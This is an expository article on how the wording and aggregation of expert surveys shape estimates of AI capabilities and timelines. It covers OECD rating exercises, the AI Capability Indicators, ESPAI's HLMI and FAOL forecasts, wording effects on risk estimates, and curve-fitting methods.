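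The first expert imagines a team that collects a few thousand price lists and trains a system to find the right figures and pass them to a calculator. Price lists are similar, so she is sure this would work and answers 100%.

The second expert treats the question as a sample of a broader skill. An adult who can work out the price of the van can probably also read a bar chart, estimate a distance on a map and spot a misleading percentage in a newspaper. The expert knows of no technique that would give one system all these abilities, so he answers 0%.

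The two experts both think that a team could build a system for price lists, but that nobody could yet build one for everyday numeracy in general. Their ratings average 50%, which suggests that they are unsure, when in fact both are sure and they only read the question differently. The better reading depends on how the answer will be used. A firm that wants to automate its quotations needs the first expert's answer, while a ministry deciding whether to keep teaching numeracy needs the second's.

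The OECD's experts were divided over numeracy in much the same way in 2021, and the OECD reports that those who imagined narrow systems generally gave higher ratings. This assumption mattered less for literacy, where most questions consist of text. The 56 numeracy questions also include graphs, images, tables and maps, so a system that handled them all would need far more varied abilities than a system for any one type. The literacy questions also resembled benchmarks and products that the experts already knew. AI research on mathematics had concentrated on other problems, such as proving theorems, so the experts had less evidence about numeracy.

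### How the OECD changed its instructions

The experts in the 2016 pilot ran into some of these ambiguities during their meeting, so they set the limits of one year and one million US dollars. They also agreed to consider only "current" techniques. Baret and colleagues explain that this meant any technique the literature covered well enough for the experts to describe what it could and could not do. A rater could therefore say yes when no product existed, but not by assuming a future breakthrough.

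The OECD kept these limits in 2021, but the experts thought one million dollars was too little and suggested the budget of a major commercial AI project instead. They also pointed out that a machine might fail a question for a trivial reason, such as having to click on the answer, and asked to imagine the question in a more suitable form. The OECD adopted both suggestions. In its later study of occupational tasks, it allowed any amount of development work as long as the techniques were established.

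Without the budget limit, experts no longer had to guess what a million dollars would buy. But a positive answer also became less informative for a ministry, since an employer will not replace a worker with a system that costs far more. The boundary between using a known technique and inventing a new one also remained vague, so two experts could easily classify the same project differently. In the PISA study, the OECD ruled out "research to develop new approaches", while in the occupational study it allowed applied research to prepare an existing technique for a new kind of work.

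The number of systems was harder to settle. The OECD had told the PIAAC raters to imagine one system for each part of the test, but some still judged each type of question separately. For the later studies, the OECD wrote a framework document that explained which skill the test measures, what makes a question difficult and how examiners mark the answers. It also included nine or ten sample questions, which Baret and colleagues compare to training data because the questions show an expert the range the imagined system must handle.

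The OECD also asked experts to outline a system that could take the whole test, and then to rate how well that system would do on each question. This probably works better than just telling them to imagine one system, because an expert who has just described a program for reading price lists will notice that it cannot interpret a map. The descriptions also let the experts see what their colleagues had in mind.

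Sample questions cannot fully define a skill. To define numeracy fully this way, the OECD would have had to list every kind of problem that a numerate adult can solve. Baret and colleagues add that experts will read only a limited amount of preparatory material when the survey is already long.

In September 2022, the OECD tried the new instructions on four specialists in mathematical reasoning by AI, who rated the numeracy questions again. They now agreed on the range of questions the system had to handle, but they differed over the date. The experts who gave the highest ratings argued that a team starting work then would succeed in less than a year. The expert who gave the lowest ratings was judging existing systems, which could not pass the test, though he agreed that they probably could within a year. The OECD concluded that experts should consider a shorter period. If the period were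 very short, the question would be almost the same as asking about existing systems, which the OECD could simply test.

It is hard to tell how much the new instructions helped. The four specialists' ratings varied less than those of the 11 experts in 2021, but the specialists knew more about the subject and answered nine months later. Ratings of the PISA science questions were also fairly close together, but those questions are mostly text, and experts' ratings of the literacy questions had been about as close under the old instructions. To isolate the effect of the wording, the OECD would have had to split the same group at random and give half the old instructions and half the new ones, much as it did with rewards.

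### Yes, no, maybe and how sure

In 2016, experts could answer Yes, No or Maybe. Discussion showed that some had used Maybe when they did not know, while others had used it for a hesitant Yes. In 2021, the OECD therefore asked, "How confident are you that AI technology can carry out this task?" Experts could choose 0%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 100% or "Don't know". An answer of 25% meant that AI probably could not do the task, and 50% meant complete uncertainty. The larger group in the PISA study could choose any figure from 0% to 100%.

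The new scale made hesitant answers easier to interpret but complicated comparisons with 2016. The OECD converted the 2021 answers back into the old categories, counting 0% and 25% as No, and 75% and 100% as Yes. An expert who leaned towards Yes might have chosen Maybe in 2016, and the OECD left Maybe answers out when working out the majority. In 2021, the same expert would probably have chosen 75%, which counted as Yes. The share of literacy questions that most experts thought AI could answer rose from 55% in 2016 to 80% in 2021. Language models improved greatly over those five years, so much of the rise is probably real, but the change of scale may have added to it.

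The new scale also combines how well AI performs with how sure the expert is. Suppose one expert has studied the best available system closely and knows that it correctly answers about half of all questions of a certain type. Another knows nothing about such systems and thinks they might answer all of these questions or none. Both could reasonably choose 50%, although only the first could tell a ministry much about AI.

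This also makes it risky to give uncertain answers less weight, which the OECD suggests as a way to improve its measures. In the PISA study it counted any rating between 40% and 60% as uncertain. Reducing the weight of those ratings would have discounted an expert who knew the system's exact limits as well as one who was guessing.

Averages of these ratings are easy to misread for the same reason. Across the PISA science questions, the experts' average confidence was 61%. A student who scores 61% has answered 61% of the questions correctly, but the experts' average could mean that they were 61% sure a system would answer each question correctly. The OECD acknowledges that average confidence is not comparable with human scores. Yet in the introduction to the same chapter, it groups this figure with the literacy and numeracy results and describes them all as matching human performance in the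 middle or upper part of the range.

The OECD could separate an expert's estimate from their uncertainty by asking two questions: how many of 100 similar questions the system would answer correctly, and how far the true number might be from that estimate. An expert who knew the system might say 50, give or take five, while one who didn't might give a range from zero to 100. But each expert would then have to give 226 answers for the 113 literacy and numeracy questions.

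A "don't know" option gives experts who lack the relevant knowledge an alternative to answering 50%. It doesn't help experts who have misunderstood the question, because they don't realise they have. In most of the OECD's assessments, at least a fifth of the ratings were uncertain on 39% to 54% of the questions. In the 2021 numeracy survey, where the experts disagreed most, the figure was only 18%. Each expert could be confident about the system they had in mind, and the scale didn't show that these systems differed.

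Written reasons can reveal this kind of misunderstanding. If one expert writes "easy to train on price lists" and another writes "no system can do all of this", the organisers can see that the two experts were answering different questions. But reasons take a long time to write and to read. If all 11 experts in 2021 had explained every rating, the project team would have had 1,243 comments to read.

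Experts may also skip an open question that seems optional. The OECD asked the 2021 raters which parts of a task AI could do if it could not do the whole. For example, a machine might be able to do the arithmetic in a numeracy question but fail the question because it cannot recognise an object in a photograph. Only a few raters answered, and the OECD dropped the question.

### Nurses, cosmetologists and metalworkers

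Practical work raises further ambiguities, because the result depends on the place, the materials and the people involved. Kalamova's *Assessing AI capabilities on occupational tests* describes two studies from 2022 in which the OECD asked experts to rate AI on 13 tasks from German and American occupational examinations. The tasks came from six occupations: dental medical assistant, nursing professional, cosmetologist, office management assistant, technical product designer and specialist in metal technology.

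In the first study, in July, 12 experts rated their confidence that AI could do each task, from 0% to 100%. The OECD told them to judge whether AI could achieve the same result as a person, by any method. Average confidence ranged from 10% to 92%, and was high for the written questions for dental assistants.

Some descriptions left out facts that the experts needed. One described a product designer creating a 3D computer model of a part, but did not specify the part. An expert who pictured a cup and one who pictured a car engine component would have been rating very different tasks. The description of chemical waving, which gives hair a permanent wave, omitted hair type, although this affects how long the product should stay on. Some experts searched the internet to find out what the work involved.

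Missing details may have made tasks look easier. Most tasks with short descriptions got higher ratings than those with long ones. For instance, the experts' average confidence was 35% for a manicure, which had a short description, and 19% for chemical waving, which had a long one. But Kalamova points out that a manicure may really be easier, since it probably involves less danger and dexterity. The OECD could have separated the two explanations by showing some experts a short description of a task and others a long one.

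The experts also had to decide what kind of machine to imagine. A specialised robot might do a job well but cost far more than a human worker, while a general-purpose one might lack the necessary training. A robot that works reliably in a factory, where every object is in a known position, may fail in a cluttered home. The OECD gave no guidance on robot hardware, so experts did not know whether to assume the best robotic hand in any laboratory or one that an employer could buy. Some experts suggested judging the hardware separately from the AI that controls it.

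The experts found it helpful that the OECD had divided each task into steps and asked which of them AI could do independently. This checklist was more successful than the open question about parts of a task in the numeracy survey, probably because experts only had to tick the steps. But an expert could tick every step and still reasonably doubt that AI could do the whole task, because errors accumulate. If a task has ten steps, and a robot has a 95% chance of completing each one correctly whatever happened before, it will complete all ten only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.6).

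In September, the OECD tried to move the experts' attention from the details of the work to the abilities it requires. It chose nine of the tasks, added videos, and listed the abilities most relevant to each. These came from a set of 18 abilities developed by the McKinsey Global Institute, such as fine motor skills and logical reasoning. The experts rated AI's current level in each ability on a three-point scale, and then the level a human worker would need.

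The rating scale caused more confusion than it removed. The examples for the lowest level of "social and emotional sensing" were detecting objects, lights and temperature, which have little to do with emotions and also appear under "sensory perception". The top level was often described only as "human-like", and the experts did not know whether that meant an average person or a skilled one. They were also unsure whether to rate AI's ability in general or only as far as the task required, and many chose "Don't know".

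The results were also hard to interpret. One measure was the share of required abilities in which AI reached the level the job demanded. Kalamova notes that this treats every ability as equally important. A nursing robot that met eight of nine requirements but could not hold a patient safely would score 89% and still be useless for the task.

The experts wanted scales with at least five levels, clear thresholds and concrete examples. The OECD decided to look at O*NET, a US database of occupations that illustrates levels of ability with specific tasks. Experts can more easily judge whether AI could do a named task than whether its language is "nuanced".

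### From ratings to benchmark evidence

By 2023, the OECD had concluded that better wording would not be enough. The experts' numerical ratings still differed after several revisions of the instructions, and the ratings were expensive to collect. The experts also kept citing benchmarks and competitions to justify their answers. Baret and colleagues therefore thought it made sense to use benchmark and competition results directly. This also removes some of the ambiguity, because a published test result comes from a particular system attempting particular problems.

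The OECD still needed experts to choose benchmarks, interpret the scores and cover the gaps where no adequate test existed. Some tasks lack a test because automating them would not be profitable, and others because they are so far beyond current AI that few researchers work on them. An expert may still be able to estimate how far AI is from doing these tasks.

The OECD's AI Capability Indicators, released in June 2025, combine the two kinds of evidence. The nine indicators cover abilities such as language, problem solving, creativity and manipulation of objects. Each has five levels, ranging from problems that AI has already solved (level 1) to every aspect of the human ability (level 5). According to the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, about 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment specialists helped develop the scales, and another 25 researchers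 reviewed them in late 2024.

The OECD rates AI on a scale at the highest level where its performance is "robust and reliable". It uses benchmarks and competitions where they exist, and asks experts whether a test measures the ability in question. It rated GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, at level 3 for language. According to CADE's *OECD releases framework to evaluate AI capabilities against human skills*, the model reached that level because it has an advanced grasp of meaning and can handle several kinds of input, but it went no higher because it invents statements and has limited ability to go on learning.

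An expert who places AI on one of five described levels has fewer assumptions to make than one who has to imagine a system for each of 113 questions, but some of the old ambiguities remain. "Robust and reliable" does not specify a success rate, so one expert might accept 90% and another might insist on 99%. The OECD rates the general state of the art and accepts that any particular system may lack some of the abilities at the level it assigns. A reader might assume that one system can do everything described at level 3 when the evidence comes from several. The OECD also acknowledges that some scales compare AI with an average person and others with an expert.

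The ratings date from November 2024, about seven months before the OECD published them. The OECD planned to update them from the beginning of 2026 and to start a monthly survey of experts that year on abilities that public benchmarks do not cover. The survey is modelled on a University of Chicago panel that regularly asks economists what they think of specific statements. Such a survey could avoid many of the earlier ratings' problems by using precise statements, but its organisers would still have to specify the system, the conditions and the success rate.

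In May 2026, the OECD (2026) used the indicators to estimate how exposed different occupations are to AI. Its AI Capability Gap index compares AI's current abilities in the nine areas with those an occupation requires. A small gap means AI is close to having the abilities needed for the job. The gaps were smallest for routine information processing and administrative work, and largest for jobs that depend on judgement, understanding other people and taking responsibility.

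Experts' judgements about AI enter this measure through the indicators. In 2025, the OECD's *Policy use cases for the AI Capability Indicators* proposed asking specialists in occupations to judge which levels a representative sample of jobs and tasks requires. The OECD would then use AI and statistical methods to extend these judgements to the rest of O*NET, which covers about 900 occupations. Computer scientists would no longer have to guess what a cosmetologist does, and the specialists in occupations would not have to know what AI can do.

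In the proposal's teaching example, adapting lessons to different pupils requires level 5 in language and social interaction and level 4 in problem solving, though the OECD calls these judgements tentative. If AI is at level 3 in language, it falls two levels short. If either rating were off by one level, the gap would be one or three, so the result depends heavily on how both groups of experts interpret the level descriptions.

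The index also leaves out the cost of using AI, which the OECD originally tried to limit to one million dollars. *Workers' exposure to AI*, a review of such measures, notes that they show what AI could technically automate, whether or not doing so is profitable. According to Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*, the OECD emphasised that the index does not predict automation or job losses, which also depend on costs, regulation and whether organisations adopt AI. InvestmentNews nevertheless reported, in *OECD maps AI's biggest job risks but LPL's chief economist sees potential upside* (2026), that the OECD had identified the workers who face the most immediate risk of displacement.

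## Wording questions about when AI will reach a capability

A forecasting question must specify everything that a question about today's AI must, such as which system counts and what it must do, and it must also cover time. In a fixed-years question, respondents are given a year and estimate how likely the capability is by then. In a fixed-probabilities question, they are given a probability and estimate how many years it will take for the capability to become that likely. Both formats elicit points on the same curve of probability over time, so a consistent forecaster should give compatible answers to both, but AI researchers forecast much later dates when the question gives the years.

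The best evidence for this comes from ESPAI, which assigns its wordings at random. In 2023, each respondent had an equal chance of getting fixed-years or fixed-probabilities questions and, to avoid confusion, kept the same form throughout. The survey also randomly assigned respondents to forecast the automation of either all tasks (HLMI) or all occupations (FAOL). Each group should therefore have about the same mix of optimists and pessimists. If groups of several hundred people still give very different answers, the difference in questions is almost certainly the cause.

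### Years or probabilities

Respondents given the fixed-years version of the HLMI question estimated how likely HLMI was within 10, 20 and 40 years. Those given the fixed-probabilities version estimated how many years it would take for the chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Grace and colleagues found that the 50% point was 34 years away for the first group and 17 years away for the second. They weighted the two groups equally to get the published date of 2047, 24 years after the survey.

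The difference is visible in the raw answers, before curve fitting. Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the 2023 data in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* and published the median answer to each question.

| Milestone | Fixed probabilities: years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | Fixed years: chance by each date |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI (all tasks) | 5, 20 and 50 years | 10% in 10 years, 30% in 20, 50% in 40 |
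| FAOL (all occupations) | 40, 70 and 100 years | 0% in 10 years, 2% in 20, 10% in 50 |

Respondents who were asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) gave a median answer of 20 years. Those who were instead asked how likely HLMI was within a given number of years gave median probabilities of 30% for 20 years and 50% for 40 years.

The same thing happened with a much more limited milestone, the automation of retail sales work. About 85% of the people asked fixed-probabilities questions thought the chance would reach 50% within 20 years. If the wording made no difference, about 85% of the other group should have given a probability of at least 50% for 20 years out. But that group's median was 50%, so many more of them must have given a lower probability.

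Grace and colleagues had already seen this effect in every forecasting question of the 2016 survey and in their pilot studies. Zhang and colleagues found it again in 2019, when most of their respondents forecast a less demanding milestone, when machines could do over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the typical person paid to do them. Fixed-probabilities questions produced timelines 57% shorter. In an analysis that also included respondents' personal characteristics, the form of the question was the only factor that made a statistically significant difference. In the 2023 ESPAI, the gap between the two forms was also larger, at 17 years, than the 11-year gap between people who had studied in Asia and everyone else.

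Earlier surveys of when human-level AI would arrive mostly used fixed-probability questions, while ESPAI averages answers to fixed-probability and fixed-year questions. ESPAI would therefore have reported later dates even if opinion had stayed the same and the definitions had matched.

Nobody has established why the two forms produce different answers. One possibility is that respondents treat the years in the question as a guide to the sensible range. Someone who sees 10, 20 and 40 years may read them as soon, later and much later, and choose probabilities to match. AI Impacts could test this by giving some respondents 5, 10 and 20 years instead. If the explanation is right, they should give a higher probability for 20 years than respondents who see 10, 20 and 40.

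Another possibility is that fixed-probabilities questions make it awkward to express the view that something may never happen. For example, *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults when an AI system would be able to perceive or feel things from its own point of view. Some respondents gave probabilities for 2024, 2034 and 2100, while others gave years for probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and could not answer "never".

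In a separate question, the researchers gave a median chance of 10%, and an average of 29%, that AI would never have such experiences. Anyone who put that chance above 10% could not truthfully answer the last fixed-probabilities question, because they believed the probability of AI having such experiences would never reach 90%. They had to name a year anyway, which Dreksler and colleagues warn may have made the forecasts too early.

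ESPAI respondents could type "never", which the researchers recorded as 100 million years. At most about one in 200 can have done so when asked about a 90% chance of HLMI, because the average answer was 457,000 years. Others may have held the same view but entered a large number because they thought one was expected. This cannot fully explain the difference between the two forms, because answers also differ for the near future, where "never" hardly matters. The median respondent expected a 10% chance of HLMI in five years under one form and in ten under the other.

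In the raw answers to the survey on subjective experience, as usual, people gave earlier forecasts when asked to name a year than when asked for a probability by a given year. The researchers' median probability for 2100 was 70%, but those asked when the probability would reach 90% also chose 2100. The gap was wider among the public, who gave 60% for 2100 in one form and expected 90% by 2075 in the other. But when Dreksler and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers, the date at which the curves reached 50% did not differ significantly between the two forms (p = 0.88).

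These results are compatible. The fixed-years question offered no date between 2034 and 2100, and many people's curves probably crossed 50% between those dates. For those people, the crossing point depends largely on how the software draws the curve. The survey therefore suggests that wording affects forecasts for the end of the century, but it provides little evidence about forecasts for the middle.

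### Tasks or occupations

ESPAI's other large wording effect is harder to explain. HLMI covers every task and FAOL every occupation, but an occupation is either a complicated task or a collection of tasks. If machines can do every task, they should be able to do every job, so FAOL should arrive at most slightly later than HLMI. In 2023, however, the forecasts gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of FAOL by 2116.

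The gap has appeared in all four editions. The 2024 figures come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on the results AI Impacts published in September 2026.

| Edition | 10% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of HLMI | 10% chance of FAOL | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 | 104 years |
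| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | not given | 2042 | not given | 2098 | 56 years |

AI Impacts collected the 2024 answers in December from authors who had published at the same six venues in 2023. It wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses (10%). After removing people it had invited by mistake, it analysed 1,580 responses, or 8% of the addresses. Some of the earlier FAOL figures come from far fewer people, 97 in 2016 and 202 in 2022, so the apparent 26-year delay in the forecast between those two editions may be partly due to chance.

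Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap, and according to Portfolio the 2024 results did not settle the question. The 2023 paper suggests four explanations.

One possible factor is the order of the questions. Before forecasting full automation of labor (FAOL), respondents estimated when AI could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate may well give a later date for all jobs than someone who goes straight to the question about "every task".

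Another difference is that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". People answering about FAOL could allow for a world war or a ban on AI research. This may explain some of the gap, but probably not most of it. In Adamczewski's reconstruction of the published curves, FAOL reaches 20% in 2051, when HLMI is a little above 50%. If the assumption about disruption were the only difference, respondents would have to believe that science had at most about a 40% chance (0.2 ÷ 0.5) of avoiding a major disruption until then, and few people are likely to be that pessimistic.

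Respondents may also have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", though their answers about particular jobs make this less likely. In Grace and colleagues' 2016 survey, respondents expected AI to be able to replace truck drivers in 10 to 13 years, surgeons in 31 to 46 and AI researchers in 80 to 124, depending on where they had studied. AI research involves the least physical work of the three, yet respondents expected it to be automated last. They also expected this to happen later than HLMI, which they predicted in 45 years, even though HLMI includes AI research. The regional figures come from small groups, but in 2023, when respondents named an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable, they also most often chose one in computing and mathematics, followed by science.

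Finally, respondents may have thought about when employers would use the machines. Both questions said "Think feasibility, not adoption", but an occupation brings to mind employers, customers and trade unions in a way that a task does not. Sarma and colleagues misread the survey in this way when they describe the FAOL estimate as one that "requires not just capability but also economic deployment", which is the opposite of what the question says.

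The distribution of answers fits this explanation. Adamczewski found one large cluster near zero and another near 100% in the probabilities respondents gave for FAOL by 2080 and by 2100. The HLMI answers never split so sharply. Two readings of the question could produce these clusters, as they did when the OECD's experts rated numeracy, but respondents who all read the question correctly could also disagree this much about the future.

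ESPAI rules out some other causes of the gap. It assigned respondents to questions at random, so the gap is not due to more pessimistic people answering about occupations. The gap also appears in the raw answers to both forms of the timing question.

The design cannot separate the four explanations because the differences always occurred together. Everyone who answered about FAOL had first thought about particular jobs, and none had seen the assumption about scientific activity. AI Impacts could separate these two differences by asking half of the FAOL group about all occupations before the particular jobs, and independently adding the assumption for half. With 774 respondents, as in 2023, each of the four combinations would have about 190 people. That should be enough to find the cause if one change accounts for most of a 69-year gap.

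Changing the order of the questions would not reveal much about whether respondents had physical work or adoption in mind. Researchers could ask in a follow-up question whether respondents had assumed that employers would need to adopt the machines. In another version of the question, they could describe a world in which machines can do every job but nobody uses them, and ask when that would become possible.

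Until someone does this, neither date is a safe summary of what AI researchers expect. People who read about the 2023 survey second-hand will probably see only the earlier date, 2047 for HLMI, rather than 2116 for FAOL. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the survey and found seven that reported either date. Six gave only the HLMI date, one gave both, and none gave only the FAOL date, though this is a small sample.

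The wording of the question affects the change in forecasts over time less than it affects the dates themselves. Between 2022 and 2023, the 50% date moved 13 years earlier for HLMI and 48 years earlier for FAOL, but both shifts were about a third of the time remaining (13 of 37 years, or 35%, and 48 of 141 years, or 34%). Both dates moved earlier again in 2024. It is reasonable to conclude that researchers came to expect faster progress, even though their answers don't establish which date they believe.

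Even this conclusion applies mainly to the 50% dates. The date for a 10% chance of HLMI moved slightly later, from 2025 in the 2016 survey to 2027 in the 2023 survey. An article that gave only the 10% dates could accurately report that researchers' forecasts had moved later.

### Examples of rare events

The largest known wording effect in this field concerns the probability of a catastrophe. Grace and colleagues report that Karger and colleagues (2023) asked college graduates about existential risk from AI in different ways and got answers that differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, roughly the difference between 5% and one in 20 million.

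The people who gave the low estimates had first seen the odds of some unlikely events, such as a one in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Either change could have lowered their estimates. The lightning example gives people a scale for very small risks. The "1 in X" format makes one in a million as easy to write as one in ten, whereas a percentage box encourages whole numbers.

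If AI researchers reacted in the same way, ESPAI's median of 5% for human extinction or similar disempowerment would mean very little. AI Impacts thinks this is unlikely. A respondent who believed the risk was 0.0001% and felt obliged to enter a whole number would have little reason to enter 5% rather than 0% or 1%. Many respondents also gave much higher figures, and it would be strange if all of them were trying to express a tiny number. In 2024, according to Portfolio, 51% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more.

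This is a good answer to the suggestion that people round up. It is less convincing if people have no settled estimate and choose one that seems moderate on whatever scale they see. For example, 5% seems low on a scale from 0 to 100, and one in a million seems low next to the odds of a lightning strike.

AI Impacts also points out that respondents who had thought a lot about the effects of advanced AI did not give lower probabilities. These respondents have presumably come across other rare events, so if such comparisons reduced people's estimates, theirs should be lower. But people may think about AI risk because it worries them, as the 2023 paper acknowledges, which could hide any reduction caused by the comparisons.

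This result may not generalise to AI researchers. AI Impacts knows of only one study that has found the effect, and AI researchers have more training with numbers than most college graduates. Even if they reacted the same way, their lower estimates would not necessarily be more accurate. Someone who has just read about lightning may be thinking more carefully about small probabilities, or may be copying the scale of the example.

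ESPAI shows a milder wording effect on the same subject. In 2023, the median probability that "future AI advances" would cause extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%. A different random group gave a median of 10% for the probability that this would happen because humans could not control advanced AI. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it cannot be more likely. The two medians were the same in 2022. Researchers evidently do not work out these probabilities carefully enough to avoid being influenced by wording, though a factor of two is far smaller than a factor of a million.

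AI Impacts could settle the matter with little effort by showing the lightning example to a random half of its respondents and, in a separate random split, asking half to answer in the form "1 in X". With as many respondents as in 2023, even a far smaller effect than the one Karger and colleagues found would be easy to detect.

### Which wording to trust

Nobody knows whether fixed years or fixed probabilities produce more accurate forecasts. In their paper on the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues found no clear guidance in the forecasting literature, although it had already documented the difference. They said the same about their own surveys in 2023. They average the two forms because they have no reason to prefer either. The average is a sensible compromise, but it would be the best estimate only if the two forms were wrong by similar amounts in opposite directions.

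The effects may also mean that many respondents have no fixed opinion. Adamczewski mentions the view that expert opinion on these questions is "undefined or unstable", so that part of the apparent disagreement between experts comes from differences between the questions. A researcher who has never thought about when AI could do every job has to make up an answer in a minute or two, and will naturally use whatever is in the question. In that case, better wording can make the answers more consistent, but it cannot produce a considered forecast.

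The organisers' main protection is to use several wordings and assign them at random, as ESPAI does, which reveals the effects of wording but doesn't remove them. If AI Impacts had used only fixed probabilities in 2023, it would have reported a 50% chance of HLMI by about 2040. If it had used only fixed years, it would have reported about 2057. Either date would have had a narrow margin of sampling error, and readers would not have seen that the wording mattered. Using several wordings means that each one gets fewer answers, which is a bigger problem for a panel of 11 than for a survey of thousands.

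Random assignment can also show that a change in wording is harmless. In 2023, AI Impacts wanted to add reducing bias to its examples of AI safety research. It gave some respondents the old list and others the new one, then asked how much society should prioritise such research. The answers did not differ significantly (p = 0.56), so the researchers combined them and could still compare the result with earlier years.

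Answers to a reworded question cannot be reliably compared with those from earlier editions unless the organiser measures the effect of the new wording. AI Impacts has kept almost all its questions identical so that it can measure changes in opinion, but this has also preserved their faults. Because of a mistake in an early edition, the fixed-years question about HLMI looks 40 years ahead at its furthest and the one about FAOL looks 50, so the raw answers for the furthest dates cannot be compared. An organiser who finds a better wording can ask both versions in one edition, then drop the old one once it is clear how much the change shifts the answers.

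Pilot interviews can reveal that people misread a question. AI Impacts asks test respondents to explain aloud, as they complete the survey, what they think each question means and how they arrive at an answer. Its suggestions about physical work and adoption came partly from this testing. A few interviews can't show how many of the eventual respondents will misread a question, and even after it is revised, respondents may overlook an instruction as plain as "Think feasibility, not adoption".

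Questions about observable milestones leave less room for interpretation. ESPAI asks when AI will be able to fold laundry "as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee", and when it will be able to download an open language model and train it further to score better on a chosen benchmark. Some of the survey's other tasks are vaguer, such as giving "good answers" to factual questions that have no definite answer. Forecasts for the milestones were also steadier than those for HLMI. Across the 32 tasks that appeared in both 2022 and 2023, the 50% date moved only one year earlier on average. Most of these tasks were expected within ten years, which explains some of the steadiness, but the shift was also smaller than HLMI's as a share of the time remaining.

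Asking about milestones lets researchers test whether fixed-year or fixed-probability questions produce more accurate forecasts. Once enough of the milestones have been reached or missed, they can compare the two randomly assigned groups' forecasts with the results. The choice of form still affects the answers, as it did for the narrow tasks in 2016.

Such a comparison would need care because fixed-probabilities questions tend to produce earlier dates for everything. If AI progresses faster than researchers generally expect, that form will look better on most of the tasks at once. Thirty-two tasks from a single decade of rapid progress are therefore much weaker evidence than 32 independent tests, and the form that did best in that decade might do worst in a slower one.

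## Combining many answers into one estimate

ESPAI asks half of its respondents for probabilities and the other half for years, so AI Impacts cannot average their answers directly. AI Impacts first turns each person's answers into a curve showing the chance that the capability will exist by any future year. It can also use the curves to compare editions of the survey, since "within 20 years" meant 2042 in the 2022 survey and 2043 in the 2023 survey.

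### From one reply to the average curve

Suppose a respondent in 2023 gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50, which were the median answers to the fixed-probabilities question. Grace and colleagues first clean the data. They turn an answer such as "2033" into 10 years, read "<20" as 20, and remove answers in which the probability falls over time. Such details have small effects. Changes to the cleaning and the code moved the 2022 survey's 50% date from 2059 to 2060.

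The researchers then fit a gamma distribution to the three answers. If *t* is the number of years since the survey, its density is

f(t) = t^(k−1) e^(−t/θ) / (Γ(k) θ^k),

where Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total probability 1. The chance that HLMI exists by year *t* is the area under this function from 0 to *t*. The shape *k* determines how slowly the chance starts to rise, and the scale *θ* stretches the curve over a longer or shorter period. For this respondent, *k* = 1.5 and *θ* = 17 fit well. The curve gives about 10% at 5 years, 50% at 20 and 88% at 50. It also supplies figures that nobody asked her for, such as 58% for 2047.

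Finally, the researchers take the mean of everyone's curves, year by year. It reaches 50% in 2047, the published date for HLMI.

A survey that asks everyone about the same probabilities can combine their answers without fitting curves to them. Müller and Bostrom reported the median answers, which put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, as they defined it, around 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075.

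### When the curve does not fit

A gamma curve has only two parameters, so matching two answers exactly leaves nothing to adjust for a third. Suppose someone expects either a quick success or a very long wait, and gives a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 10 and 90% within 100. A gamma curve through her first two answers reaches 90% after 17.6 years, regardless of her third answer.

Since no gamma curve matches all three answers, the software looks for the one with the smallest error. ESPAI's analyses squared the difference between each stated probability *p* and the curve's probability *q*, then added the squares. Adamczewski argues in his reanalysis of the 2023 data that this was the wrong measure, and recommends log loss:

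−Σ [p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q)].

The table compares two possible curves for this respondent.

| | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 100 years | Squared error | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her answers | 10% | 50% | 90% | | |
| Curve A (k = 4.5, θ = 2.4) | 10% | 50% | almost exactly 100% | 0.01 | 4.1 |
| Curve B (k = 1, θ = 30) | 15% | 28% | 96% | 0.05 | 1.5 |

Curve A has the smaller squared error, although it doesn't fit her third answer. She gave a one-in-ten chance that the capability would take more than a century, and curve A gives less than one in a trillion, but this adds only 0.1² = 0.01 to the squared error. Log loss becomes very large when a curve gives almost no probability to something the respondent thought possible, so curve B has the smaller log loss, even though it matches none of her three answers.

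Adamczewski found the same pattern in the real data. Squared error produced extremely poor fits for more than 15% of the answers he examined. In the worst cases, the curve matched two answers exactly without accounting for the third, which was always the 10% or 90% answer. One respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance of happening within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%, which multiplies the odds by 777.

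He also tried "flexible" curves, which he developed himself and which pass through all three points. They are part of a paid service whose full mathematics is secret, but anyone can inspect the fitted curves. AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* describes his changes as improvements, and the organisation plans to use his open-source code for later editions of the survey.

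Using log loss or the flexible curves changes ESPAI's average little. Adamczewski does not fully understand why, but suggests that most of the original fits were good enough. The way the curves are averaged probably also limits the effect of bad fits. Changing 90% to almost 100% greatly increases the odds, but adds only about 10 percentage points to one person's probability for that year. If 15% of the curves made this error in the same direction, the average would rise by about 1.5 points. The gamma distribution misrepresents some respondents badly, but this is not a good reason to doubt the 2047 date.

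### Means, medians and odds

The method of averaging matters much more. ESPAI averages the probabilities for each year. Averaging the years for each probability would let a few answers of "never", entered as 100 million years, outweigh all the others. Among those asked when full automation of labour (FAOL) would become 50% likely, the mean answer was 784,000 years and the median was 70 years.

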